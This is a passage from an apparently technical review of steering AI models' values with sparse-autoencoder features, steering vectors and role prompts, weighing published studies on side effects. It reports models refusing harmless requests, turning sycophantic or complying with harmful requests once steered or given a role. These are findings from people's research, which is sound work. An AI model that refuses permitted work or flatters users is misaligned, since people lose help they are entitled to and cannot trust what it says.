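A variant of the algorithm, called FCI, allows for hidden common causes and can mark two values as sharing one instead of drawing an arrow between them. Kang and colleagues have published their data, so it should be possible to run FCI on it and check which arrows remain.

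The algorithm in its usual form also assumes that there are no cycles, in which two values affect each other. This would matter less if there were no hidden common causes, because *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (2020) proves that the output can then still be interpreted correctly when there are cycles. But a graph without cycles or signs cannot show that raising one value raises a second while raising the second lowers the first, as happened with some of the behaviours Ong and colleagues steered.

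The graph may predict side effects better than the raw rates suggest. Any difference in a score counts as a change, so random variation raises both rates and makes them more alike. In the earlier example with invented figures, chance alone changed 41% of scores. If that were the true figure, Llama's rates of 0.74 and 0.46 when steered with features would correspond to real effects on about 56% of successors and 8% of other values. But this assumes that chance affects all values about equally, and scores for values with more questions or more evenly split answers will change by chance more often.

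### Better prediction or fewer side effects?

The comparison in the table doesn't show that using the graphs to guide steering mitigates unexpected side effects, although Kang and colleagues write that it does and Abootorabi and colleagues repeat the claim in their summary of that work. Both graphs are scored against the same steered answers, so the number of values that changed is identical. The unexpected rate for Gemma with role prompts is 0.56 under one graph and 0.60 under the other because the graphs differ in which of those changes they count as expected. Redrawing an arrow can make a drop in Empathy count as expected without preventing the drop.

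The graph could in principle reduce side effects if someone used it to choose which value to steer, or to avoid targets with many successors. Showing that would take an experiment comparing the side effects of steering choices made with and without the graph, which Kang and colleagues did not run. They do show that a graph learned from a model's answers predicts changes in further answers better than the reference graphs do.

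### Do the results show that models' values differ from people's?

Kang and colleagues also conclude from the comparison that the models' values are structured differently from human values. The strength of this evidence depends on what the reference graph represents. They prompted GPT-4o to build it from Schwartz's theory and common sense, include as many relevant links as possible, and follow a format illustrated with four arrows, such as one from Understanding to Empathy. Most of the 17 values are not among Schwartz's ten, and his theory doesn't specify which value causes which. GPT-4o therefore had to guess most of the graph, so the graph's failure is weak evidence about Schwartz's circle.

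Kang and colleagues also tried other reference graphs. Gemma and Llama each drew a graph of how values affect one another, but neither model's graph matched that model's answers better than the learned graph did. A graph based on the groupings in ValueBench had too few links to give reliable results. The researchers also asked 47 people whether one value directly causes the other in each of the 136 pairs, and if so, which. The graph built from these responses gave similar results to GPT-4o's.

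The survey doesn't rely on a language model, but it still records people's opinions about how values work. People may be as mistaken about this as the two models were about themselves. A fairer comparison would give people the same questions and run the same algorithm on their answers.

Studies that compare models' answers with people's answers find more similarity. Rozen and colleagues found that when a prompt named a value, the answers of the models they tested came close to the pattern in answers from 53,472 people. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) reports the same for simulated populations in which prompts give each member particular values. All the models tested matched the correlations found in people well, and did so more closely when the population's mix of values was modelled on real people. Larger models and those with better benchmark scores weren't consistently closer.

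The two sets of findings may be compatible, because Kang and colleagues' roles don't name any values. Rozen and colleagues also tried personas of two or three sentences that the models had written themselves, which are closer to Molly's biography. With the least random setting, GPT-4's distance from the human pattern was 0.25 with these personas and 0.23 when the prompt named a value. For Llama 3.1 8B, the distance was 0.58 with the personas and 0.18 when the prompt named a value. A small model's values may follow the human pattern only when the prompt mentions values.

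### Looking for the circle among steering vectors

If a model's internal directions for values follow Schwartz's circle, the circle might predict side effects without the need to collect thousands of answers. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this with 20 values and about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a given value and one that is neutral towards it. Most of the questions come from a collection of arguments on topics such as politics and religion, which crowdworkers had labelled with values. Language models wrote the neutral answers, and a manual check found 89 of 100 generated answers valid.

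They used seven steering methods to find a direction for each value. Four start from how the model's activations differ between the two kinds of answer. These include ordinary steering vectors and Sparse Activation Steering, which changes many SAE features together. The other three search for any direction that makes the model prefer the value-expressing answer, whether or not it matches how the model represents the value.

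For each method, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of the 20 directions from each direction to remove what they all share. They then calculated the cosine similarity of all 190 pairs and compared the results with the cosine rule for the circle. The table gives the rank correlation for Qwen3.5-9B before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For the model before tuning, the last column shows how many percentage points more often it chose the answer expressing the target value.

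| Method | Correlation with the circle, before tuning | After tuning | Gain in target value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Based on differences in activations* | | | |
| Sparse Activation Steering | 0.51 | 0.33 | +10.0 |
| Ordinary steering vectors | 0.46 | 0.24 | +11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | +9.4 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | +9.7 |
| *Based on the model's choice of answer* | | | |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | +8.9 |
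| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | +9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | +5.5 |
| *No steering (activations alone)* | 0.22 | 0.13 | |

OPT raised the target value almost as much as Sparse Activation Steering did, but its directions barely match the circle. A method can therefore raise a target value even if its directions don't reflect how values are related in people. Even the best correlation, 0.51, leaves about three quarters of the variation in the rankings unexplained. Abootorabi and colleagues point out that human data also fit the circle only approximately, so a perfect score isn't a sensible goal.

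The SAE-based method's lead over ordinary vectors doesn't hold in Llama 3.1 8B, where ordinary vectors scored 0.50 and the SAE-based method scored 0.42. The 0.50 is uncertain, because a separate comparison of model families gives 0.37 for ordinary vectors in the same model. The broader difference between the two kinds of method is much more certain, since it appeared in both models and remained with a new sample of questions and with paraphrased ones.

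Some arguments may have helped to build the directions for more than one value, which could explain part of the fit. Crowdworkers could give one argument several labels, and neighbouring values seem especially likely to share arguments. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured arguments with a single label, which then made up about half the sample, the correlation for Sparse Activation Steering in Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31. The correlation for unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the change of sample may explain part of the drop under steering.

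The circle is probably a weaker guide to the two models in Kang and colleagues' experiments, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT. Abootorabi and colleagues tested neither, but they found that larger models fit the circle better and that instruction tuning lowered the fit for every method. With ordinary steering vectors, the fit was 0.13 in a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, 0.30 with 4 billion and 0.41 with 12 billion. The 0.13 could be chance. Both of Kang and colleagues' models are instruction-tuned, and Gemma-2B-IT is also small.

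### Steering one value and testing the other nineteen

Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects, so Abootorabi and colleagues also measured the effects. They steered towards each of the 20 values in turn and recorded how much more or less often the model chose the answers expressing each of the other 19, which gives 380 ordered pairs. Each value had about 20 held-out test questions, so one changed answer moves a result by about five percentage points.

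Some steering directions raise nearly everything, and some values rise whatever one steers. To remove both tendencies, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average for each steered value and for each measured value. They then multiplied each remaining effect $R_{ab}$ by the similarity that the circle predicts and took the average:

$$F = \frac{1}{380}\sum_{a \neq b} R_{ab}\,\cos(18^\circ \times k_{ab})$$

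Here $k_{ab}$ is the number of steps between the two values. *F* is positive when steering favours neighbours over opposites. *F* was clearly positive for the activation-based methods and close to zero for the other three.

A second measure reflects only whether the effects decline steadily with distance around the circle, regardless of their size. It is 1 for a perfect decline and 0 for no trend. In Qwen, the methods based on activations scored 0.33 to 0.83 and the others 0.08 to 0.20. In Llama, the first group scored 0.43 to 0.99, while the others scored below zero, so they tended to favour opposing values over neighbouring ones. Raising a target value with one of these other methods could therefore change other values in ways the circle would not have predicted.

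Abootorabi and colleagues describe the better methods as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposing ones. But because they subtracted averages, a value that appears suppressed may have risen. Suppose steering towards Achievement raises Power by 12 points, Benevolence by 4, and all the other values by an average of 8. After subtraction, if the measured values are otherwise alike, Power scores +4 and Benevolence −4. The circle may therefore predict which values gain more without predicting which ones fall. Yu and colleagues' results are more direct on this point, since most of the changes they found in Schwartz's values went in the predicted direction.

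The evidence that a good fit to the circle leads to orderly side effects is also thin. Across the 14 combinations of method and model, *F* had a correlation of 0.84 with fit and 0.78 with the gain in the target value, and 14 cases are too few to separate the two. In Llama, three of the four methods based on activations raised the target by about 18 to 20 points, compared with 6 to 7.5 for the methods based on answers, so some of their advantage on *F* may come from stronger steering. The fourth, ODESteer, raised the target by only 6.6 points in Llama but still scored better on both measures than the methods based on answers.

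All these transfer tests used models without instruction tuning. Instruction tuning weakens the circular pattern among the directions, so side effects in a chatbot may follow that pattern less closely.

### Is a rise in a compatible value a side effect?

Abootorabi and colleagues count it as a success when steering towards Achievement also raises Power, even though that is a side effect. They think a direction that captures what Achievement means should change related values too, and that a method that raises Achievement alone may be producing the right answers through a shortcut.

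This makes most sense for simulating people. A researcher who wants a model to answer as an ambitious person would expect some interest in status as well, and would find complete indifference to it less convincing. Rozen and colleagues use the pattern of correlations between human values to test whether a persona's answers are coherent.

A developer building a study assistant might raise Achievement so that the assistant encourages students to aim higher, without wanting it to recommend gaining control over their classmates. The developer could use the circle to predict that Power would rise too, but the rise would still be unwelcome. It may also be avoidable, since people can value success without much interest in power, even if the two usually go together.

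The measure *F* can't serve this second purpose. If a method changed only the value it targeted, all 380 effects would be 0, and so would *F*. But a method that changed other values a great deal, in no particular order, would also score 0. The near-zero scores of OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer could therefore reflect erratic side effects, small ones, or some of each. The average size of the 380 changes before any subtraction, counting rises and falls alike, would show which of these methods have small side effects.

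## What changes beyond the values a questionnaire measures?

A values questionnaire doesn't measure whether a steered model still knows chemistry, treats social groups alike or refuses harmful requests. Researchers have used other tests to measure these in models steered with SAE features, steering vectors and role prompts. The three methods work differently, so a result for one is only indirect evidence about the others.

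### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early large test of SAE features, used 29 features related to social bias and political ideology from an SAE with millions of features. It added a multiple of each feature's direction to the residual stream throughout the question and the answer, at nine steering strengths between −20 and 20. It ran every test on every feature, so its results show, for example, how a feature for abortion affected answers about immigration.

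The researchers first looked for steering strengths that left the model's knowledge intact, testing it on MMLU and a set of questions about medical research. Accuracy was highest at strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range, in some cases until the model was unusable. The researchers were surprised that all 29 features shared this range. The numbers don't carry over to other models, because their residual stream vectors differ in length.

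Within the range, they measured social bias with BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Many of its questions leave out the information needed to answer them. A model gets a higher bias score if it still picks the person who fits a stereotype.

Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age. Someone who had read only the label might have expected less gender bias and no change in age bias.

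The political features had side effects too. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the model chose conservative answers when a feature went from −5 to 5.

| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | −47 | −25 |
| Political neutrality and independence | +18 | +24 |

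The pro-life feature changed answers about immigration far more than a feature specifically about immigration, which shifted them by only 3.9 points. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the concepts behind the features may be correlated. That seems plausible, since people who write against abortion often take conservative positions on other subjects, and the model learned from such text.

The neutrality feature is harder to judge. It raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, an even split, which is arguably what a neutrality feature should produce. But if a model leans left to begin with, making it more neutral will also make it more conservative, and some users would see that as a side effect.

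Two features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", gave more encouraging results. Raising either one tended to lower bias on all nine of BBQ's dimensions. Increasing the balance feature from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17%, disability bias by 7% and the overall bias score by about 3%, without lowering accuracy on BBQ. The neutrality feature may have lowered accuracy slightly, possibly because a more cautious model answers that it can't tell even when the text contains the answer.

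### Why the label doesn't settle the effect

The researchers' main lesson was that the texts in which a feature is active don't determine what steering with it will do, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's disclaimer feature also shows. They had labeled the features with automated methods, which capture the topics of such texts. A feature active in discussions of gender bias could be active whether the writer condemns the bias or displays it, so the label doesn't indicate in which direction the feature will steer the model.

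Some of the smaller effects, such as a difference of 3.9 points, may be noise. The researchers estimated each result from ten sampled answers per question, and the scores fluctuated visibly even near a strength of 0. A difference of 21.6 points is less likely to be noise. The researchers also steered the model while it was reading the question, so part of an effect could come from a change in how the model interpreted the question.

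### The cost of steering a refusal feature

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found no safe range like Anthropic's for the feature they studied in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. To make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests, they looked for features that were active while it was refusing one, chose the feature that most reliably increased refusals, and clamped it to a high level. The table also includes a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

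| Phi-3 Mini | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |

Unsurprisingly, a refusal feature also makes a model refuse harmless requests. The loss of accuracy is harder to explain, because the steered model got more benchmark questions wrong without refusing any. On MMLU, which has four options per question, it picked option C much more often than the others, and at a clamp of 12 its accuracy was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

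To test whether safety conflicted with knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues also amplified a feature for Western philosophy. Accuracy fell again, sometimes more than with the refusal feature, and the model wrote that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from this kind of steering in general. Steering with a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B similarly raised refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 80% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 68% to 59%.

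The SAE's imperfect copy of the residual stream can't explain the losses, because O'Brien and colleagues added the reconstruction error back. The steering strength at which each effect appears matters more. Phi's answers mostly began to change at clamp values above 10, but at 10 the model had already lost ten points on MMLU. In Claude, by contrast, steering features changed answers substantially at strengths below those that harmed its knowledge.

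The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Phi-3 Mini is a much smaller model, its SAE had only 24,576 features, and the steering took place at the sixth layer. O'Brien and colleagues think a larger SAE might offer finer features with narrower effects, but neither team tested this. For now, researchers need to measure the safe range for each model and SAE.

### Steering vectors can shift politics and manners

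*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test that used steering vectors instead of SAE features. The researchers applied five methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to reduce refusals, social bias or hallucination (false or unsupported claims), one at a time. They then measured the effects on other behaviors, using 18 datasets in nine groups.

They summarise the side effects in one number, which they call entanglement:

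$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y'_d - y_d\right)^2}$$

Here $y_d$ is the score on dataset *d* before steering, $y'_d$ is the score after it, and *n* is the number of datasets outside the target. With four datasets, *E* is 10 whether one score changes by 20 points and the rest stay the same or all four change by 10 points. Squaring removes the sign, so an improvement counts as much as a decline. *E* measures how much steering disturbs a model, but not whether the disturbance is harmful or concentrated in one dataset.

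Reasoning barely changed, with entanglement below 2 points in every case. Social behaviour and normative judgement changed most, by more than 10 points in Llama and about 5 in the other two models. Social behaviour includes agreeing uncritically with the user, favouring particular brands and prolonging conversations needlessly. Normative judgement covers everyday moral dilemmas and political opinions, so it is the part of the benchmark closest to human values.

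Steering against refusal often made models more sycophantic, and in some combinations of method and model it lowered scores on the moral dilemmas by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political opinions by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left. Gemma tended to shift left and Llama right. A developer who only wanted fewer false claims could therefore change a model's politics, and testing a different model first wouldn't show in which direction.

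Reasoning may have stayed stable partly because Siu and colleagues discarded any combination of layer and steering strength that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, kept settings that plainly damaged the model. When Siu and colleagues removed their filter, entanglement often more than doubled for steering against refusal and hallucination.

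### Refusals can change while knowledge stays flat

Researchers often use knowledge tests to check that steering has done no harm. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these tests can miss. "Persona" in the title refers to persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, in this case sycophancy or hallucination. The study used neither role prompts nor SAE features.

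One group of researchers added the vectors during training and removed them before anyone used the model. For example, if developers have to train a model on data that would make it more sycophantic, adding the sycophancy vector to the residual stream makes training less likely to build the trait into the model's weights. Other researchers had recommended this method because it preserves MMLU scores.

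Tang and colleagues increased the steering strength from 0 to 3 and measured how often the resulting models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark.

| Model | Hallucination vector | Sycophancy vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 48% → 48% |

MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series, even though steering changed behavior outside its target. The hallucination vector affected refusals much more than hallucination, which still appeared at a rate of at least 70% in every model at full strength.

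This side effect was mostly welcome, but the vector may mainly have prevented damage from training. The models at a strength of 0 had been trained on the data without steering, and the hallucination data seems to have weakened their refusals.

The sycophancy results also depend on the safety test. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with harmful requests was unchanged on HarmBench, fell from 67% to 61% on a second benchmark and rose from 42% to 59% on a third. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the small changes could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the falls of 39 to 85 points under the hallucination vector, which are large and consistent.

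### Do roles make a model less accurate?

Early research on roles, which most papers call personas, found larger effects than later studies usually did. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gave ChatGPT-3.5 and three other models 19 roles, each defined by race, gender, religion, disability or politics. The models answered questions from 24 datasets in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine.

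When asked directly, ChatGPT-3.5 denied that physical disability affects mathematical ability. But its accuracy across all the datasets was 33% lower in the role of a physically disabled person than in the role of an able-bodied one. In the disabled role, 58% of its errors were refusals to answer based on the person's supposed limits. The role of a religious person cut its accuracy in college chemistry by 69%. It also scored higher on ethics in the role of an Obama supporter than in the role of a Trump supporter.

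One of the three role instructions told the model to mirror the person's "knowledge and abilities", which encourages it to guess what the person doesn't know. But being religious doesn't imply knowing less chemistry, so the guesses still reveal a stereotype. The problem was smaller in GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model, where 42% of the 19 roles significantly lowered accuracy on at least one dataset, compared with 80% for ChatGPT-3.5.

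Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested more ordinary roles, such as lawyer, mother or friend. They tried 162 of them on open models from four families, using 2,410 factual questions from MMLU. Compared with giving no role, none significantly improved the models' answers. Most made no difference, and some made them slightly worse.

Picking the best role for each question after the fact would have raised accuracy considerably, but methods for predicting that role often did no better than choosing one at random. We would expect this if roles change answers haphazardly, because with 162 roles answering a four-option question, at least one is very likely to be right.

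Details in a role prompt can affect a model's accuracy even when they have nothing to do with the task. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, told nine models that they had a certain name or favourite colour and tested them on 27 tasks. In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. That figure compares the model without a role to the worst of 12 names or six colours, so it isn't a good estimate of a typical name's effect. But names and colours also lowered accuracy on average, and larger models weren't reliably more robust. Molly Lopez's name could therefore affect Gemma's or Llama's answers separately from her job or personality.

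Typical effects may still be tiny. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), changing only the word for the role lowered the probability of a correct answer by an average of 0.0027 for a student described in negative terms. Few users would notice this statistically significant drop.

Expert roles have produced conflicting results. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that a relevant expert role did no significant harm in 78 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the shortest expert descriptions and 66.3% with the longest. The two findings may be compatible, because many of the 27 tasks in the first study had only a few hundred questions, and a drop of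 three or four points could easily fail to reach significance.

Hu and colleagues also found that expert roles helped models extract information and match a requested tone or format, but made them worse at coding. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when told to act as a mathematics expert. Models with more training in following system prompts lost more accuracy under a role. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts, which would fit the general rise in compliance that Han and colleagues found under value prompts.

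### A kinder tone isn't the same as less bias

A role with a kind personality might be expected to treat people more fairly. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Their roles were high or low in one of six personality traits, such as agreeableness or honesty-humility. For social bias they used the BBQ questions where the only correct answer is "unknown", and scored them as

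$$B = 100\,(1 - A)(2s - 1)$$

where *A* is the share of correct answers and *s* the share of errors that match a stereotype. If a model gets 30% of the questions wrong and 80% of those errors are stereotyped, its score is 100 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 18. A model whose errors go equally in both directions scores 0, however many it makes.

Without a role, GPT-4o-mini had a bias score of 0 for gender, race and sexual orientation but 70 for physical appearance. Giving the models a personality mostly left such remaining biases unchanged or increased them. Roles low in a trait produced the most bias, and one low in honesty-humility reached the maximum score of 100 for physical appearance.

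Role prompts changed the tone of open-ended text but didn't consistently narrow the differences between groups. Suppose a model's descriptions of two groups score 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale of how positive they sound, and a kinder role raises these scores to 0.5 and 0.7. Both groups get warmer descriptions and the average score rises, but the gap between the groups is still 0.2.

Wang and colleagues had earlier found that roles high in agreeableness or honesty could reduce measured bias, so the question isn't settled. Feng and colleagues tested only personality traits, so a prompt that asks directly for impartial answers could still work better.

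The roles also had side effects on personality. Feng and colleagues measured how far the other five traits moved for each point that a prompt moved its target trait, and compared this with data from 25,914 people. When prompts raised a trait instead of lowering it, the average mismatch grew from 0.34 to 0.69 points in GPT-4o-mini, from 0.51 to 0.87 in Llama, and only from 0.30 to 0.37 in DeepSeek. Making a role highly conscientious may therefore change its other traits in ways we wouldn't predict from human data.

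### Roles can cause refusals or remove them

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often 16 models refused harmless tasks when given a role defined by race, religion, gender or disability. The models included instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, the two that Kang and colleagues steered. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama3-8B refused 23.5% of the time with a role, about 14 percentage points more than without one. Gemma-2B refused only 0.2% of the time.

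Refusals triggered by a role could affect Kang and colleagues' value orientations for Llama. A refusal scores 0, so a role that triggers refusals pulls every value towards 0 and would seem to have weakened several values when the model had only stopped answering. The effect may be small in their data, since their biographies don't mention race or religion and their questions are less sensitive. Reporting the number of refusals for each role would show how large it is.

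Refusals under a role have become rarer in most newer models. Llama3.1-8B refused 6.1% of the offensiveness questions and Llama3.2-3B only 0.1%. In Gemma, refusals became more common, and Gemma2-9B refused 13.2% of the questions with a role but almost none without one. The refusal rate also depended on the role, averaging 14.7% for a Black person and 4.2% for an able-bodied person. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the task and the model matter more than the role, and that earlier work overestimated the effect of roles.

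Roles can also make models refuse less. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that in socially sensitive psychology experiments, either of two roles sharply reduced refusals compared with no role. Researchers who compare a model's answers with and without a role may therefore be comparing different sets of cases, because the model without a role refused to answer many of them.

The effect of a role prompt depends on the role it describes. When Hu and colleagues gave a model the role of a safety monitor, it refused 70.9% of harmful requests on one benchmark, up from 53.2%. Other roles make a model's language more toxic. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, collected over 1.4 million texts in which four Chinese models spoke about social groups in the style of various people. Some combinations of role and group produced text more than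 40 times as toxic as the same model's default. These were extreme cases, and some of the prompts asked for negative statements. The size of the increase depended jointly on the role, group, wording and model.

A role can also make a model worse at judging which requests to refuse. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000. At the start of a conversation, the models complied with more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones than they did without a role.

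Over more than 100 rounds of conversation, the characters faded and the models' personality scores moved back towards their defaults. Refusals of harmful requests rose towards the level without a role, but refusals of harmless requests increased further in conversations about the character. Kang and colleagues put each question to a role on its own, so their scores are most comparable to the first round. If Molly's values fade as these characters did, both the intended change and its side effects could be quite different late in a long conversation.

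## Do SAE features steer values more precisely than prompts?

Kang and colleagues conclude that SAE features steer values more precisely than role prompts. Their clearest evidence is the number of values each method changes. On average, giving Gemma-2B-IT a role changed 14.6 of its 17 value orientations, while raising one feature changed 4.3. In Llama3-8B-IT, a role changed 7.7 on average and a feature 4.2. On these figures, a feature would be much better than a role for lowering Achievement while leaving the other 16 values alone.

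They attribute this to a role acting directly on more values than a feature does. That is plausible, because each part of a biography is associated with several values, whereas a feature is a single direction.

Their other measure, the rate of unexpected change, is almost the same for SAE features and prompts. It is the share of values that changed even though the value causal graph did not mark them as effects of the target.

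| | Gemma, roles | Gemma, features | Llama, roles | Llama, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of values changed, out of 17 | 14.6 | 4.3 | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| Rate of unexpected change | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

### How can both measures be right?

The count covers every feature, including those that changed nothing. The rate for a given target covers only the features that changed that target.

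Gemma's features change 4.3 values each on average, but Kang and colleagues report that the features that change a target value also change about half of the other 16. Both can be true only if some features change many values and others very few. The real features won't divide so neatly, but suppose that 13 of the 25 change no values and the other 12 change nine each. The average is then 4.3, as in Gemma. If Achievement is the target, each feature that changes it also changes eight of the other 16 values, which gives a rate of 0.5, close to the reported one.

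Among features that change the target value, about half of the other values change too. This rate matters more to someone choosing a feature, because nobody would steer Achievement with a feature that doesn't change it.

The rate of unexpected change also excludes the changes that the graph predicted, which are side effects too. In Llama, features changed 74% of the predicted values and roles changed 57%. If we count both predicted and unpredicted changes, Llama's features were no more precise than its roles.

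The same arithmetic does not work for roles in Gemma. If a role changes 14.6 of 17 values on average, then a role that changes the target should usually change at least 13 or 14 of the other 16, a rate of about 0.85. But Kang and colleagues report rates of 0.69 for the values their graph predicted and 0.56 for the rest, which would fit an average of at most ten or eleven changed values. So the average and the rates must come from different answers or from different definitions of a change. Roles probably change more of Gemma's values than features do, but the true gap may be much smaller than ten values.

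### A weak method can look precise

Kang and colleagues did not match the two methods for how far each moved the target value. They needed roles that differed in many ways at once because they also used the answers to infer the graph. They did not choose Molly Lopez's job or personality type, for example, to raise Achievement. They also raised every SAE feature by the same factor of 100, whether that had a large effect or none.

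This matters because a weak intervention has few side effects of any kind. Suppose a feature raises Achievement by 0.1 and moves the other values by 0.05 on average, while a role raises Achievement by 0.4 and moves the others by 0.15. If someone strengthened the feature until it also raised Achievement by 0.4, and its side effects grew in proportion, it would move the other values by 0.2. The role would then be more precise, even though the feature had smaller side effects at its original strength.

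The coarse scoring makes this worse, because a feature that slightly weakens the model's preference for Empathy counts as having no effect on it if none of a test role's six or so answers change.

Even Kang and colleagues would keep role prompts as a more comprehensive tool for cases where the relations between values don't work as expected.

### Features against explicit value instructions

An explicit value instruction is a closer match for a feature than a biography is, because the instruction and the feature each target one value. For each value, Kang and colleagues chose the feature that raised it most effectively and the one that lowered it most effectively. They compared these with instructions to favour or disfavour the value, counting how many of the 25 test roles showed a rise, a fall or no change in it.

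Neither method was better overall. In Gemma, features were better at raising values and instructions were better at lowering them, while the reverse was true in Llama. Kang and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned an imprecise meaning for some values, which would make instructions about those values less effective. Model size could also matter, since prompts change value rankings less easily in small models than in large ones. The features also had an advantage because they were selected from 25 candidates, while each instruction had only one wording.

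Kang and colleagues still favor features overall because features have milder side effects. But they base this on a comparison with role prompts, and they report no side-effect figures for explicit instructions. An instruction that names one value could well change fewer other values than a role prompt's biography does. It could also change some that a biography wouldn't, since Han and colleagues found that value prompts make models more compliant in general.

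### Abortion and immigration prompts in Claude

Anthropic's test of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet included a small comparison with prompts that did measure side effects. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) describes five prompts about abortion and five about immigration. Each gave the model a position, from strong support to strong opposition, and told it to respond accordingly. The model then answered multiple-choice questions on both topics, so the effect of an abortion prompt on answers about immigration is a side effect.

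The table compares these prompts with the pro-life feature from the same project. Each row shows how many percentage points the share of conservative answers changed between two opposite settings. The last column is the change in the other topic divided by the change in the target topic.

| Change | Target topic | Other topic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-life feature, from −5 to 5 | +50.0 | +21.6 | 0.43 |
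| Abortion prompts, from general support to general opposition | +70.2 | +35.2 | 0.50 |
| Abortion prompts, from strong support to strong opposition | +55.0 | +7.6 | 0.14 |
| Immigration prompts, from general support to caution | +47.6 | +22.3 | 0.47 |
| Immigration prompts, from strong support to strong opposition | +48.8 | +12.3 | 0.25 |

The feature's ratio falls within the range for prompts. In the table, the strongly worded prompts steered most precisely, but one feature is far too small a sample to rank the methods.

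The prompts' effects were also hard to predict. Telling the model to oppose abortion in all circumstances produced fewer anti-abortion answers (68%) than telling it to oppose abortion in general (83%). With the balanced immigration prompt, the model chose anti-abortion answers 51% of the time, about as often as with the two prompts against immigration. The political neutrality feature also brought answers about abortion close to an even split. Durmus concludes that the comparison between prompting and feature steering is not clear-cut and probably depends on the use.

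This experiment is closer to testing values than most, but it covers opinions on two political topics that are strongly linked in American public debate. It is less obvious what is linked to a value like Achievement. The prompts also stated a position outright, so the prompting results apply more to explicit value instructions than to roles like Molly's.

### Are features strong enough?

Prompts are much better than SAE features at changing the target without spoiling the text, and precision is of little use without that ability. In *AXBENCH*, Wu and colleagues tested how well different methods could make Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters include a given concept in their answers to ordinary instructions. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model, drawn from the published labels of SAE features.

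A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on three points: how well it included the concept (*c*), how well it followed the instruction (*i*) and how fluent it was (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a model can't make up for gibberish by mentioning the concept often. For features and steering vectors, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and tested it on the other half.

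Averaged over both models and all layers, prompting scored 0.894, ordinary steering vectors 0.239 and SAE features 0.165. Compared concept by concept, prompts beat SAE features 94.5% of the time. Raising the steering strength made every method that changes the model's internals worse at following the instruction.

*AXBENCH* scores don't measure side effects on other concepts. A method could score well even if it introduced unrelated subjects, as long as the answer stayed fluent and relevant. But a feature that damages the text before it produces the desired effect already has a serious side effect.

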